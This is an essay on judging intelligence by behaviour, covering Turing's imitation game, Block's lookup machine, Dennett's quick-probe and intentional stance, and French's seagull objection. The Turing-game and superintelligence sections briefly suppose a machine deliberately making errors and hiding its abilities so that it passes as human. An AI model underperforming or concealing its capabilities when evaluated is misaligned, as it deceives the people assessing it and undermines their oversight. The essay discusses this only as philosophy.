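# Judging Intelligence by Behaviour: Machines, Firms and Governments

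## What is a behavioural test of intelligence?

In a behavioural test of intelligence, the judge considers only how a system responds to situations and ignores any knowledge of its inner workings. Suppose somebody puts a hard question to a stranger, a chess program and a tax office, and gets a good answer from each. The stranger explains why most coasts have two high tides a day although the Earth has only one moon. The chess program finds a forced mate in seven moves. The tax office correctly works out what a widow owes on a house that her husband owned through a foreign company. Most people would readily call the stranger intelligent and hesitate over the program, but it would probably not occur to them to ask whether the tax office is intelligent.

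To judge the stranger, they would need to ask only a follow-up question or two, in case he had read about tides that morning. They might try the chess program on something other than chess, where it has no answers at all, or ask how it picks its moves. For the tax office, they would want to know whether the answer came from one gifted clerk or from the way the office divides and checks its work, and whether the office would handle next month's hard case as well.

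A request for more evidence of intelligence may be a request for more behaviour, such as answers to other questions, harder questions or questions on another day, or it may be a request to look inside the system. Judging a system by its structure, origin or internal processing is called design inspection. It includes reading a program's code, tracing a memo through an office, or noting that something is made of silicon rather than neurons. A driving test, by contrast, is purely behavioural, because the examiner judges only how the candidate drives. The same distinction appears in research on artificial intelligence. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, describes how the standard textbooks classify approaches to AI by whether they aim at human likeness or a wider notion of rationality, and by whether they treat intelligence as a property of behaviour or of internal processes.

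### Evidence or definition

People who defend behavioural tests may be defending either of two claims. The modest claim is that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, as fever is good evidence of infection. Fever is not itself infection, and it sometimes has another cause. The ambitious claim is that being intelligent consists in responding, or being able to respond, in certain ways. On this view, once we knew all of a system's actual and possible responses, we would have nothing more to learn about whether it is intelligent.

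Anyone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence can change their verdict after learning how the behaviour was produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* repeats an easy case from the philosopher James Moor, in which a machine does splendidly in conversation but turns out to have been run by a person by remote control. Everyone would then revise their opinion of the machine. The harder case is a machine that produces all its own answers by a method that strikes us as stupid. The method could still count against the machine if behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but it is irrelevant if intelligence consists in behaviour.

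Stating the ambitious claim exactly requires the notions of necessary and sufficient conditions. Passing a test is sufficient for intelligence if everything that passes is intelligent, and necessary if everything intelligent passes. Passing cannot be necessary, because someone cleverer than all her examiners could fail by refusing to write anything, and she would be no less intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar example of a machine that must pose as human to pass but has moral objections to lying, so it fails when the judge asks whether it is a machine. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) compares the demand that every intelligent thing pass to treating the ability to speak English as a requirement for having the faculty of language.

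Silent visitors and honest machines are what Pantsar calls false negatives, intelligent systems that a test misses. They do not count against the claim that passing is sufficient for intelligence. A critic of that claim needs a false positive, a system that passes without being intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block supplied the most famous candidate, a machine that looks up all its replies in a stored list. A defender can also revise the test to handle the silent visitor by asking about her capacity (what she could do if she were willing) instead of what she tends to do. Block himself worked through this revision before attacking it.

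The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that many people have held that passing a behavioural test is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. It sets out three weaker positions. Passing might be logically sufficient but not necessary. It might be sufficient unless something else we know defeats the inference, as the remote control does. Or it might only raise the probability that the system is intelligent, by an amount that depends on the length of the questioning, the skill of the judges and the number of runs. On this last view, a long series of successes against varied and skilful judges would be much stronger evidence than one short success against a careless judge.

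Enough long test runs can make it arbitrarily unlikely that a system passed by luck, but they cannot rule out that it used a method that reliably gives good answers and yet, in the critic's opinion, involves no intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known behavioural test comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He argued that if common usage determined the meanings of "machine" and "think", an opinion poll would answer the question, which he considered absurd.

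In the game, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be doing so too. Both answer in writing, ideally over a teleprinter, so that their voices don't identify them. Turing proposed replacing the original question with whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

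Scholars disagree about whether the machine in Turing's paper is supposed to pass as a woman or as a human being of either sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia favours the second reading, based on the rest of the paper and Turing's other writings from the period. People now call this version the Turing test. A judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and must say which is which. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, describes it as a test of human-level intelligence in machines.

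The typed channel is the most philosophically important part of the test. It separates intellectual capacities from physical ones. Turing saw no point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to mark a machine down for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The channel also keeps the interrogator from inspecting the machine's design.

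The questions and answers sent over the wire can still cover a very broad range of subjects. In Turing's specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The witness then solves a small chess ending, taking fifteen seconds to give checkmate. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, it pauses for about half a minute and replies 105621 instead of 105721. Turing may or may not have intended this error, but he says later in the paper that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

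The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing pointed out that examiners already use the game, without the second witness, in the viva voce, an oral examination meant to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. He imagined one about a sonnet that opens by comparing somebody to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to Christmas. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas. A recording of someone reading the poem could not answer these questions, and neither could a student who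 had memorised one good answer.

Turing also believed that in about fifty years programmers would get computers to play the game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an ordinary judge would pick out the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. He expected this to take a storage capacity of about 10⁹. He measured capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so this is a billion binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of his day had about 165,000 binary digits.

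Turing's standard for the game was a comparison with how often a human impostor succeeds. The five minutes and the 70 per cent belong to his forecast, not to this standard. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell machine from human better than chance, since tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats both figures as adjustable, and notes that elsewhere Turing put a machine's success in an unrestricted version at least a hundred years off. Computers did not meet the forecast in 2000. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) holds that large language models can now pass, though what such results show is disputed.

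Whether a computer can pass the test is a separate question from what passing would show. A person might be sure that no computer will ever pass, yet agree that anything that did would be intelligent. Another might expect computers to pass easily without taking that as a sign of intelligence.

It is unclear whether Turing meant anyone to run the test. Gonçalves argues that Turing offered it as a thought experiment about the power of digital computers, and that the public contests of the 1990s and later, which gave prizes for chatbots built to fool judges, have little to do with it. Turing's paper partly supports this reading, since he said that he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then in working order. But he also said that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, which suggests that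 he would have liked to see the results. Pantsar takes it seriously as a test to carry out.

The result of a behavioural test depends on the judge as well as the machine. Gonçalves cites a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing. Someone who can explain and predict its behaviour is little tempted to call it intelligent, while someone else may readily do so. Gonçalves takes this to be one reason Turing wanted average interrogators rather than experts on machines. I think that in any such test a naive judge may see too much intelligence in a machine and an expert too little, because an ability can look less impressive once one knows how it works, whether or not it should.

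### Consciousness and understanding

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that if we can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, then we can be sure another man thinks only by being that man. Rather than argue endlessly about this, people adopt the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Turing did not deny that there is a mystery about consciousness, but he doubted that anyone needs to solve it before answering the question in his paper.

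Intelligence here means how well a system solves problems, answers questions and reaches goals, and across how wide a range of tasks. We can assess this without having a view on whether the system is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences. For example, we can find out how well a tax office handles difficult cases without deciding whether it feels anything.

Understanding is more awkward, because the word has two uses. In the examiner's use, a student understands the sonnet if she can cope with new questions about it, and that is part of what a behavioural test measures. The philosopher John Searle used the word differently. In his Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating the characters and produces replies that make sense to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the replies.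 As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, someone could accept that no computer thinks and still regard the Turing test as a good test, so long as no unthinking computer could in fact pass it. Searle's kind of understanding, like consciousness, is not the subject here. Anyone who believes that nothing can be intelligent without it will think it unfair to separate the two, and will object to behavioural tests from the start.

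### Superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far cleverer than even the most gifted people in almost every field, and he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the now usual definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions compare performance with that of humans. The 1998 paper explicitly leaves open what a superintelligence consists of, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious.

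The definition's most demanding requirement is breadth. A chess program that beats every grandmaster greatly exceeds human performance in one domain but falls far short of the definition. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community, for two reasons. The first is about behaviour, since they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The second is that they are not intellects, which is a point about what sort of thing they are.

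Turing's game cannot detect a superintelligence, because it measures likeness to a human. In the usual version, as Pantsar notes, the best a computer can do is match the human. In a rival reading by the philosopher Susan Sterrett, a man and a machine each try to pass as a woman, and the machine can beat the man, but only at impersonation.

Superior ability is a handicap in the game. Kabbach argues that the test is aimed at average rather than exceptional human intelligence, so a machine has to make the mistakes that ordinary people make, and flawless spelling could count against it. Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do very poorly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him immediately. He added that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong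 but set it aside, arguing that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well.

That answer is good enough for someone who wants to know whether machines can reach the human level, but it doesn't help above that level. A superintelligence that didn't hide its abilities would fail the game, and so would a pocket calculator. A superintelligence that hid them, by doing sums slowly and getting some wrong, would pass with the same record as an ordinary person. Proudfoot, in an earlier article that Pantsar quotes, asked why a criterion of intelligence should rest on deception when the machine could just be given a series of tasks. Scored tasks at least allow a system to do better than the people who attempt them. They also suit a tax office, which decides cases but could hardly pass for a person.

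## Why might behaviour be enough to go on?

We judge that our friends can think by what they say and do, almost always without examining their brains. Philosophers have defended behavioural tests of machines partly by pointing to this habit, and partly by asking how anything could behave intelligently across a wide range of situations without being intelligent.

### The same standard for people and machines

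Turing's "polite convention" that everyone thinks suggests a short argument from parity:

1. We credit other people with thought because of how they behave.
2. It would be arbitrary to ask more of a machine than we ask of people.
3. So we should credit a machine with thought if it behaves as thinking people do.

The usual objection is that we have more than behaviour to go on when we judge people. Each of us knows that we think, and that our neighbours have brains much like ours and grew up in much the same way. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* adds that we credit people with thought first because they look human, and only then because they reply coherently. This probably describes our habits, but looking human does little to justify the belief that someone thinks, since a waxwork looks human too.

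Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, lists three reasons that philosophers have given for believing in other minds. Other people behave as we do in similar circumstances, they share our biology and evolutionary history, and the best explanation of their behaviour is that they have thoughts and desires. Only the second reason excludes machines. The other two start from behaviour, and some writers now use the third to argue that large language models are intelligent. Kaas considers even these arguments too partial to humans, and asks about an alien that has passed the Turing test. If we knew nothing else about it, we probably wouldn't deny that it could think.

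The objector also has to say in which respects a thinker must resemble us. Computers and nervous systems are both electrical, but Turing thought this similarity, which people made much of, was superficial. The Victorian inventor Charles Babbage had planned a digital computer made entirely of wheels and cards, which could in principle have done the same calculations. Turing therefore recommended looking for similarities of function instead. It is hard to see how anyone could find out which similarities matter except by checking which ones accompany intelligent behaviour.

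Knowing that other people are built like us lets us generalise from very little. If a stranger explains the tides well, we assume that she could also plan a journey or spot a lie, since people who can do one can generally do the others. This assumption is unsafe for machines, since a chess program can play well and be unable to do anything else.

Suppose that a thinking candidate passes a hard interview nine times in ten, while an unthinking one passes one time in a thousand. A pass then multiplies the odds that the candidate thinks by 900. Someone who gave a human candidate odds of 999 to 1 beforehand will barely change their mind. Someone who gave a machine odds of 1 to 999 will now consider it about as likely as not to think, and after a second pass will put the odds at about 800 to 1 in its favour. That last figure holds only if the two interviews are independent, so that a trick that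 got an unthinking machine through the first wouldn't help it in the second.

The objection therefore weakens the parity argument only partly. It is a good reason to give machines longer and more varied tests than we give people, but not to disregard the results, unless one is already certain that no machine could think, in which case no test could make a difference.

### Block's Martians

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines that we meet Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from ours. We learn each other's languages and trade, and we enjoy their films and write for their journals. Human and Martian psychologists then discover that the two species process information quite differently. Block asks whether we should conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. "Obviously not!" he answers, since that conclusion would be "crude human chauvinism".

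Block compares the difference between humans and Martians to the difference between two competent engineers' designs for the same machine. If the machine has to draw inferences from English sentences, one engineer might store the sentences in English and write rules of inference that work on English directly. Another might first translate them into an artificial language that makes their logical form plain, which simplifies the rules but adds a translation step. Humans and Martians differ by a whole series of such choices. If both designs do everything equally well, calling only one of them intelligent seems mere prejudice.

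The example is more persuasive because Block is a critic of behaviourism. His paper defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He sees no conflict between this view and his verdict on the Martians, because psychologism requires only that some kinds of processing rule out intelligence, not that all processing unlike ours does. The kind he proposes ruling out is looking up every reply in a stored list.

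A critic who has looked inside a machine must therefore explain what is wrong with what he found, beyond its being unfamiliar or simple. Turing noticed that people easily skip this step. He wrote that when someone describes a method by which a machine could do something supposedly beyond machines, listeners are rarely impressed, because the method is mechanical and seems to them "really rather base". A neuroscientist's description of how a person does the same thing might well sound base too.

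Block also explains why a familiar argument against behaviourism is weaker for intelligence than for states such as pain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it, and we can just as easily imagine actors who show every sign of pain but feel nothing. So no pattern of behaviour is either necessary or sufficient for pain. An intelligent being could likewise hide its intelligence, but it is much harder to imagine an unintelligent being perfectly pretending to be intelligent, because working out what an intelligent person would say to each new question seems to require intelligence. Block grants that it seems to, but he goes on to argue that a machine could give such answers without being intelligent.

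### How hard it is to hold a conversation

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposed two ways of telling a machine from a human being. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) quotes both. He argued that a machine might produce words but would never arrange them to reply appropriately to everything people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. He also thought that a machine might do some things better than any of us but would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from knowledge.

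Descartes believed that a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each particular action, while "reason is a universal instrument which can serve for all contingencies". He thought no machine could have enough arrangements to deal with everything that comes up in life or in conversation, so anything that does deal with it must be using reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that Descartes would have accepted the Turing test as a good test of whether a machine can think, though he was confident that every machine would fail it.

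Descartes called it inconceivable that a machine could hold an open conversation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes this confidence to the clockwork automata of Descartes's day. A clockwork duck needs new cogs to perform a new trick, but as Turing explained, a single digital computer with enough storage can carry out any computing process given the right program. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera think that large language models appear to hold open conversations. If so, Descartes was wrong about machines, but he may still have been right that doing so takes reason.

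Dennett defended a modern version of that claim in *Can Machines Think?*, a chapter first published in 1985 and reprinted as Dennett (2004). He thought people badly underestimate how hard the Turing test is. His quick-probe assumption is that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. If this is true, a judge can learn about all these other abilities from a conversation, without testing each one.

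One of his sample questions comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denied a group a parade permit because they advocated violence. Who advocated violence? Almost everyone answers that the group did. If "advocated" is changed to "feared", "they" means the committee. The two sentences have the same grammar, so a reader can't use grammar to work out who "they" are. The reader has to know that committees grant permits to keep the peace, that marchers sometimes break it, and that an official who expects a riot will tend to refuse a permit. A judge who suspects a lucky guess can ask whether the committee would have refused a group of nuns, or what would follow if the committee itself wanted a riot.

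Any system trained on published text may well have been trained on this example by now, but a judge can make up a new one in a minute. For instance, the librarians asked the students to leave because they were shouting, or because they wanted to lock up. The quick-probe assumption depends on this supply of new questions, each drawing on a different piece of ordinary knowledge.

Dennett illustrated the logic of a quick probe with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a day chosen at random, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, look at a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular elaborate fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all four on an ordinary day almost certainly offers a great deal else, so the test can work even though the fish dish doesn't itself make a city great.

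A small town could also pass by renting a Rembrandt and hiring an orchestra for the day. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint about machines, using the example of a school inspection. The inspector finds that the pupils know a great deal about eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. He is about to approve the school when he learns that the principal expected these questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. If a machine built to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be very impressive, but the post predicts that the first machines to pass will be ones designed to do so.

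Fooling a careless judge takes much less than this. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist. As Block describes it, the program searched each remark for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked so that "father" took priority over "everybody". If the speaker said "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind when he thought of his father. If it found no key word, it returned to an earlier remark or used a stock phrase. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities, and it would have failed the parade question at once.

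ELIZA is therefore a reason not to trust just any conversation, but it doesn't refute the quick-probe assumption, which is about a judge who actually probes. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986) reports Dennett's view that people had misunderstood and misused the test, but that its unrestricted form was "plenty strong if well used". Dennett later became warier of inferring a mind from an impressive performance. In *The Singularity* (2015), he attributed recent advances in AI to mining data without understanding it.

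Gonçalves has a different answer to the coached school, which is that Turing would have excluded it. In his 2025 defence of the test, he argues that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, a condition that rules out ELIZA. He cites a 1951 broadcast in which Turing discussed speeding up a machine's learning by choosing its experiences. Turing warned that one could easily choose them so that the machine grew into a structure fixed in advance, and he called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside.

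This is plausible as history, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a purely behavioural test. To apply the rule, a judge must find out how the machine came to be the way it is, which is a form of design inspection. The judge could instead make coaching useless by asking about things nobody could have prepared the machine for. This keeps the test behavioural, but such questions become harder to find as machines learn from more of what people have written.

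### Predicting a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. Dennett distinguished three ways to do this. In the first, which he called the physical stance, you measure the state of the computer's circuits and apply the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but no one could finish the calculation before the game ended. In the second, the design stance, you read the program and work out what it will do, assuming the computer runs it correctly. This is easier, but you need to have the program and understand it, and the method fails if the hardware breaks down.

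When you take the intentional stance towards a chess computer, you treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules and where the pieces are, and you ask what such an agent would do. You don't need to know the computer's physics or its program. If you leave your queen where a pawn can safely take it, you can predict that the computer will take it.

This prediction succeeds because it relies on the goal and the position, which you can see, and doesn't require knowing the program's hidden method. Programs can choose moves in very different ways, but any program that plays well has to take free queens, because one that didn't would lose. The better a system is at reaching its goal, the less its method matters to such a prediction. *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a reader's review of his essays, reports that he advocated this stance for judging people, animals and machines.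 People also take this stance towards a firm when they say it wants to enter a new market.

Dennett needs a further premise to get from prediction to intelligence. He held that when the intentional stance reliably predicts what a system will do across many situations, the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense in which anything has them. One difficulty is that the stance also predicts what a thermostat will do. We could say that it wants the room to be at twenty degrees, believes that the room is at eighteen, and so turns on the heating. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very modest case of a system with beliefs. One could also answer that talk of belief adds nothing here, because anyone who knows that a strip of metal bends as it cools can predict the thermostat just as well. No equally short description of a good chess program's mechanism would let us predict its moves.

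Useful predictions can also come from a false description. Navigators have long found their way by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though no such sphere exists. Dennett's critics say that beliefs and goals might be convenient fictions too. He replied that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which someone who refused to use the stance would miss. That pattern may be enough for judging intelligence. A person who denies that the program "really" wants to win can still agree that it finds good moves in positions it has never met, which is the ability at issue. They can also point out that the stance stops working outside chess, which shows how narrow the ability is.

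### A pass as evidence

James Moor made a modest claim for the Turing test in 1976, proposing that we treat it as a source of evidence. A machine's replies support the hypothesis that it thinks, just as other people's replies support the hypothesis that they do. Kaas, who largely agrees, quotes Moor as saying that our knowledge of other people's thinking "has an inductive basis". Dennett made a related point in a late essay, *Turing's Brainchild*. He called the test "just scientific", though many people regard it as behaviouristic, because whatever thinking is, it ought to show in its effects on the world.

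Evidence about a machine's insides might overturn the conclusion that it thinks, as in Moor's case of the machine run by remote control, but that doesn't mean we need such evidence before we can reasonably draw the conclusion. Moor's reading depends on this distinction, which critics often miss. Similarly, drivers have good reason to trust a bridge that has carried lorries for thirty years. If an engineer finds that the cables have rusted through, the drivers should change their minds, but their earlier trust was still reasonable.

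Moor and Kaas disagree about how much a conversation can cover. Moor thought it misleading to count the Turing test as only one test, because a judge can use it to examine almost any activity that would be evidence of thought. Kaas thinks the test measures only conversational intelligence, and that we should want other evidence before concluding that a machine thinks like a human. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and shogi intelligently but cannot hold a conversation.

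Kaas seems right about activities that people can describe well without being able to do them. Someone can pass a written exam on sailing and still be unable to sail a boat. But for much intellectual work there is little or no gap between describing and doing, because the work itself can be typed, as with a proof or legal advice. How much a conversation can establish depends on whether the judge asks for the work itself or only for talk about it.

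Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, observes that philosophers generally consider the test hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence. Yet Shieber thinks that if a machine really passed a full version of it, only "orneriness" would make us deny that it was intelligent. The inductive reading also reconciles these attitudes, because it treats a pass as very strong evidence of intelligence rather than proof, so an unlikely discovery could still overturn it.

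### French's seagulls

The cognitive scientist Robert French raised a different worry in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagined an island where the only flying creatures are seagulls. Two philosophers there want to know what flight is, so they agree that anything they can't tell from a seagull on their radar screens must be able to fly. Only seagulls ever pass this test, while helicopters and bats fail, so the philosophers learn about being a seagull rather than about flight.

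French thought the Turing test had the same defect, in that it detects only human-like intelligence. A judge can ask questions that depend on having lived a human life, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. People find the name ugly because of thousands of associations with similar sounds, though they can't say exactly why they dislike it. An intelligent being that had never eaten breakfast or heard English slang would answer differently, and the judge would be able to tell it wasn't human.

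Turing himself gave the standard reply, that passing was meant to be sufficient but not necessary. An islander can conclude that whatever passes the seagull test flies, as long as she concludes nothing about whatever fails. French accepted this, but he complained that such a test would be useless in practice because almost nothing that deserved to pass could do so. He was writing before anyone had trained a program on billions of human-written sentences, and programs may now be able to learn many of the associations people form through experience from text alone. But his complaint still holds for any intelligence that is unlike ours and doesn't imitate us.

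Gonçalves explains why Turing accepted such a restrictive test. Until 1949 Turing had been content to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence. Critics including Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and wanted mastery of human language instead. Gonçalves compares Turing's response with the philosopher Karl Popper's advice that the idealisations in a thought experiment should be concessions to one's opponent. On this account, Turing took the ability that his opponents considered the mark of thought and asked what they would say if a machine had it. He was not defining intelligence as the ability to talk like a human.

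Gonçalves believes that machines now have intelligence, and he suspects critics of changing their standards to deny it. He describes an "AI effect", in which people think a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, then decide that it didn't. He asks who, before language models, would have claimed that learning and using a language required no intelligence.

A critic who changes his standard for intelligence only because a machine has met it deserves rebuke, but there can be a good reason to change it. Many people once supposed that anything able to beat a chess master would be clever in general. Chess programs then beat the masters and could do nothing else, so people learned that skill at chess can exist without the abilities that accompany it in humans. If conversation turned out to be separable from other abilities in the same way, the quick-probe assumption would be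 false, and Dennett's judge could no longer infer those abilities from a machine's conversation. We could test this by giving a machine that converses well many other kinds of task.

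## Could a system pass by lookup, without intelligence of its own?

Giving a machine many kinds of task would expose one that could only converse, but not one that already had a good answer stored for every task anyone could set it. Block describes such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He first spends several pages improving the behaviourist's definition of intelligence, so that the machine will count against the best version of it.

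### From passing a test to having a capacity

The crudest definition equates being intelligent with passing the Turing test, so the test cannot be wrong. A machine that typed at random and by luck produced an hour of good conversation would count as intelligent, while a clever machine that failed because of a blown fuse would not.

Block's next version replaces passing with a disposition to pass. A disposition is how something would behave in various circumstances. A glass is fragile, for example, if it would break when dropped, whether or not anyone drops it. The random typist has no disposition to give sensible answers, because on another try it would almost certainly type nonsense.

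Block also removes the judge from the definition. Judges can be too easy to fool, like the people who confided in ELIZA, or they can mark a machine down for its "machinish" style of thought. He replaces the judge's verdict with the notion of a sensible reply, and he lets the behaviourist assume that someone can define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence. He doubts that anyone can, and calls this an enormous concession. The new definition of conversational intelligence is the disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must be able to reply sensibly to anything the questioner might have typed, as well as to what he did type.

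Philosophers had three standard objections to defining mental states by dispositions. First, Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what people are disposed to do depends on their other beliefs and desires. Someone who wants an ice cream won't take the one you offer if she thinks it is axle grease or would rather not owe you a favour. Second, Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but never show it. Third, a paralysed person may be in pain but unable to express it.

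The clever candidate who refuses to write anything is also intelligent but not disposed to show it, so Block moves from dispositions to capacities. A system has a disposition if it gives a certain reply whenever it receives a certain remark. A capacity adds conditions about the system's internal state, such as that its input and output organs work and that it wants to reply well. Both the paralysed person and the silent candidate have the capacity to talk sense. Not every condition can be added, though. Block notes that surgeons could conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but that doesn't mean Carter had the capacity to bear children.

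After this change, an intelligent system that hides its intelligence, or cannot show it, no longer refutes the definition. A critic now needs a system that can reply sensibly to anything and yet is not intelligent. The standard objections don't supply one, because pretending perfectly to be intelligent seems to require intelligence. Block designed his machine to reply sensibly to anything without being intelligent.

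### The list of conversations

Block imagines every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of such strings is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words and typing speed is limited. Most of them are gibberish, but some read as conversations in which one party, who types the even-numbered sentences, always replies sensibly. A very large, well-funded team picks out all of these and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team might give them a single personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's.

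The machine only has to search the tape, and all it does with the words is check whether they match. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. If the judge opens with "Do you like Brahms?", the machine might find a conversation that continues "Only the slow bits." If he then asks which slow bits, it finds one in which Aunt Bertha names a movement.

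In a smaller version, the programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. The conversations form a tree, and the judge's remarks determine which branch the machine follows. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the programmers must record pauses too. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that took equally long over both would give itself away.

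Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956. The philosopher Pruss (2024) uses it differently, to argue that we can know without experiment that some possible machine would pass a Turing test of limited length.

This lookup machine, which philosophers often call Blockhead, can reply sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour, so it counts as intelligent under the improved definition. Block thinks anyone who knows how it works will see that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He believes the same method would work for behaviour in general. If a robot's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, it can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, and programmers could in principle record a suitable movement for each sequence.

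### Radios, grandmasters and echoes

A two-way radio also gives sensible replies when there is an intelligent person at the other end. Nobody credits the radio with intelligence, since it only carries the person's words. Block regards his machine as another conduit, carrying the intelligence of its programmers. But the programmers finished their work before the test began, so the machine can reply sensibly without anyone's help. The radio lacks that capacity because someone has to hear each question and answer it, so only the machine is a counterexample to the capacity definition.

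Block expects readers to object that he is just giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the other board, copies the reply back, and continues this way. He is sure to get either a win and a loss or two draws. This is an impressive result, but the grandmasters are really playing each other, and Jones got the method from a comic book. Block says that people who stop admiring Jones when they learn this have not changed the meaning of any word, because our concept of intelligence already implies that a performance is misleading to the degree that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. Shieber gives a six-line program that uses the same trick on the Turing test, by sending each of two judges'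 remarks to the other.

More behavioural evidence would expose Jones and the radio. Jones has nobody to copy if he plays one grandmaster alone, and the radio falls silent if someone switches off the set at the other end. (A similar doubt arises about a firm, which might only relay its members' intelligence.) But the lookup machine has no outside source that a judge could disconnect during its hour-long test. This makes it a much stronger case against behavioural tests than the stories Block compares it with.

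Block denies that this reasoning would rule out intelligence in every machine that runs a program people wrote. He replies that programmers could give a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, and that whatever it then worked out would be its own, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents had a lot to do with it. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as stupid if the tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. So the machine lacks intelligence because matching strings is too elementary to count as intelligent, not because the cleverness belongs to somebody else.

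If Block is right about the machine, a capacity for sensible replies is not sufficient for intelligence, and at least one kind of internal processing rules intelligence out. This doesn't imply that all intelligent systems must work in the same way, so it is consistent with his verdict on the Martians. Block doesn't say what kind of processing intelligence needs, beyond a certain "richness" that may have something to do with applying abstract principles. He compares his argument to refuting a definition of life by pointing out that it would include paper clips, which one can do without having a better definition.

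### Is the fault in the behaviour after all?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

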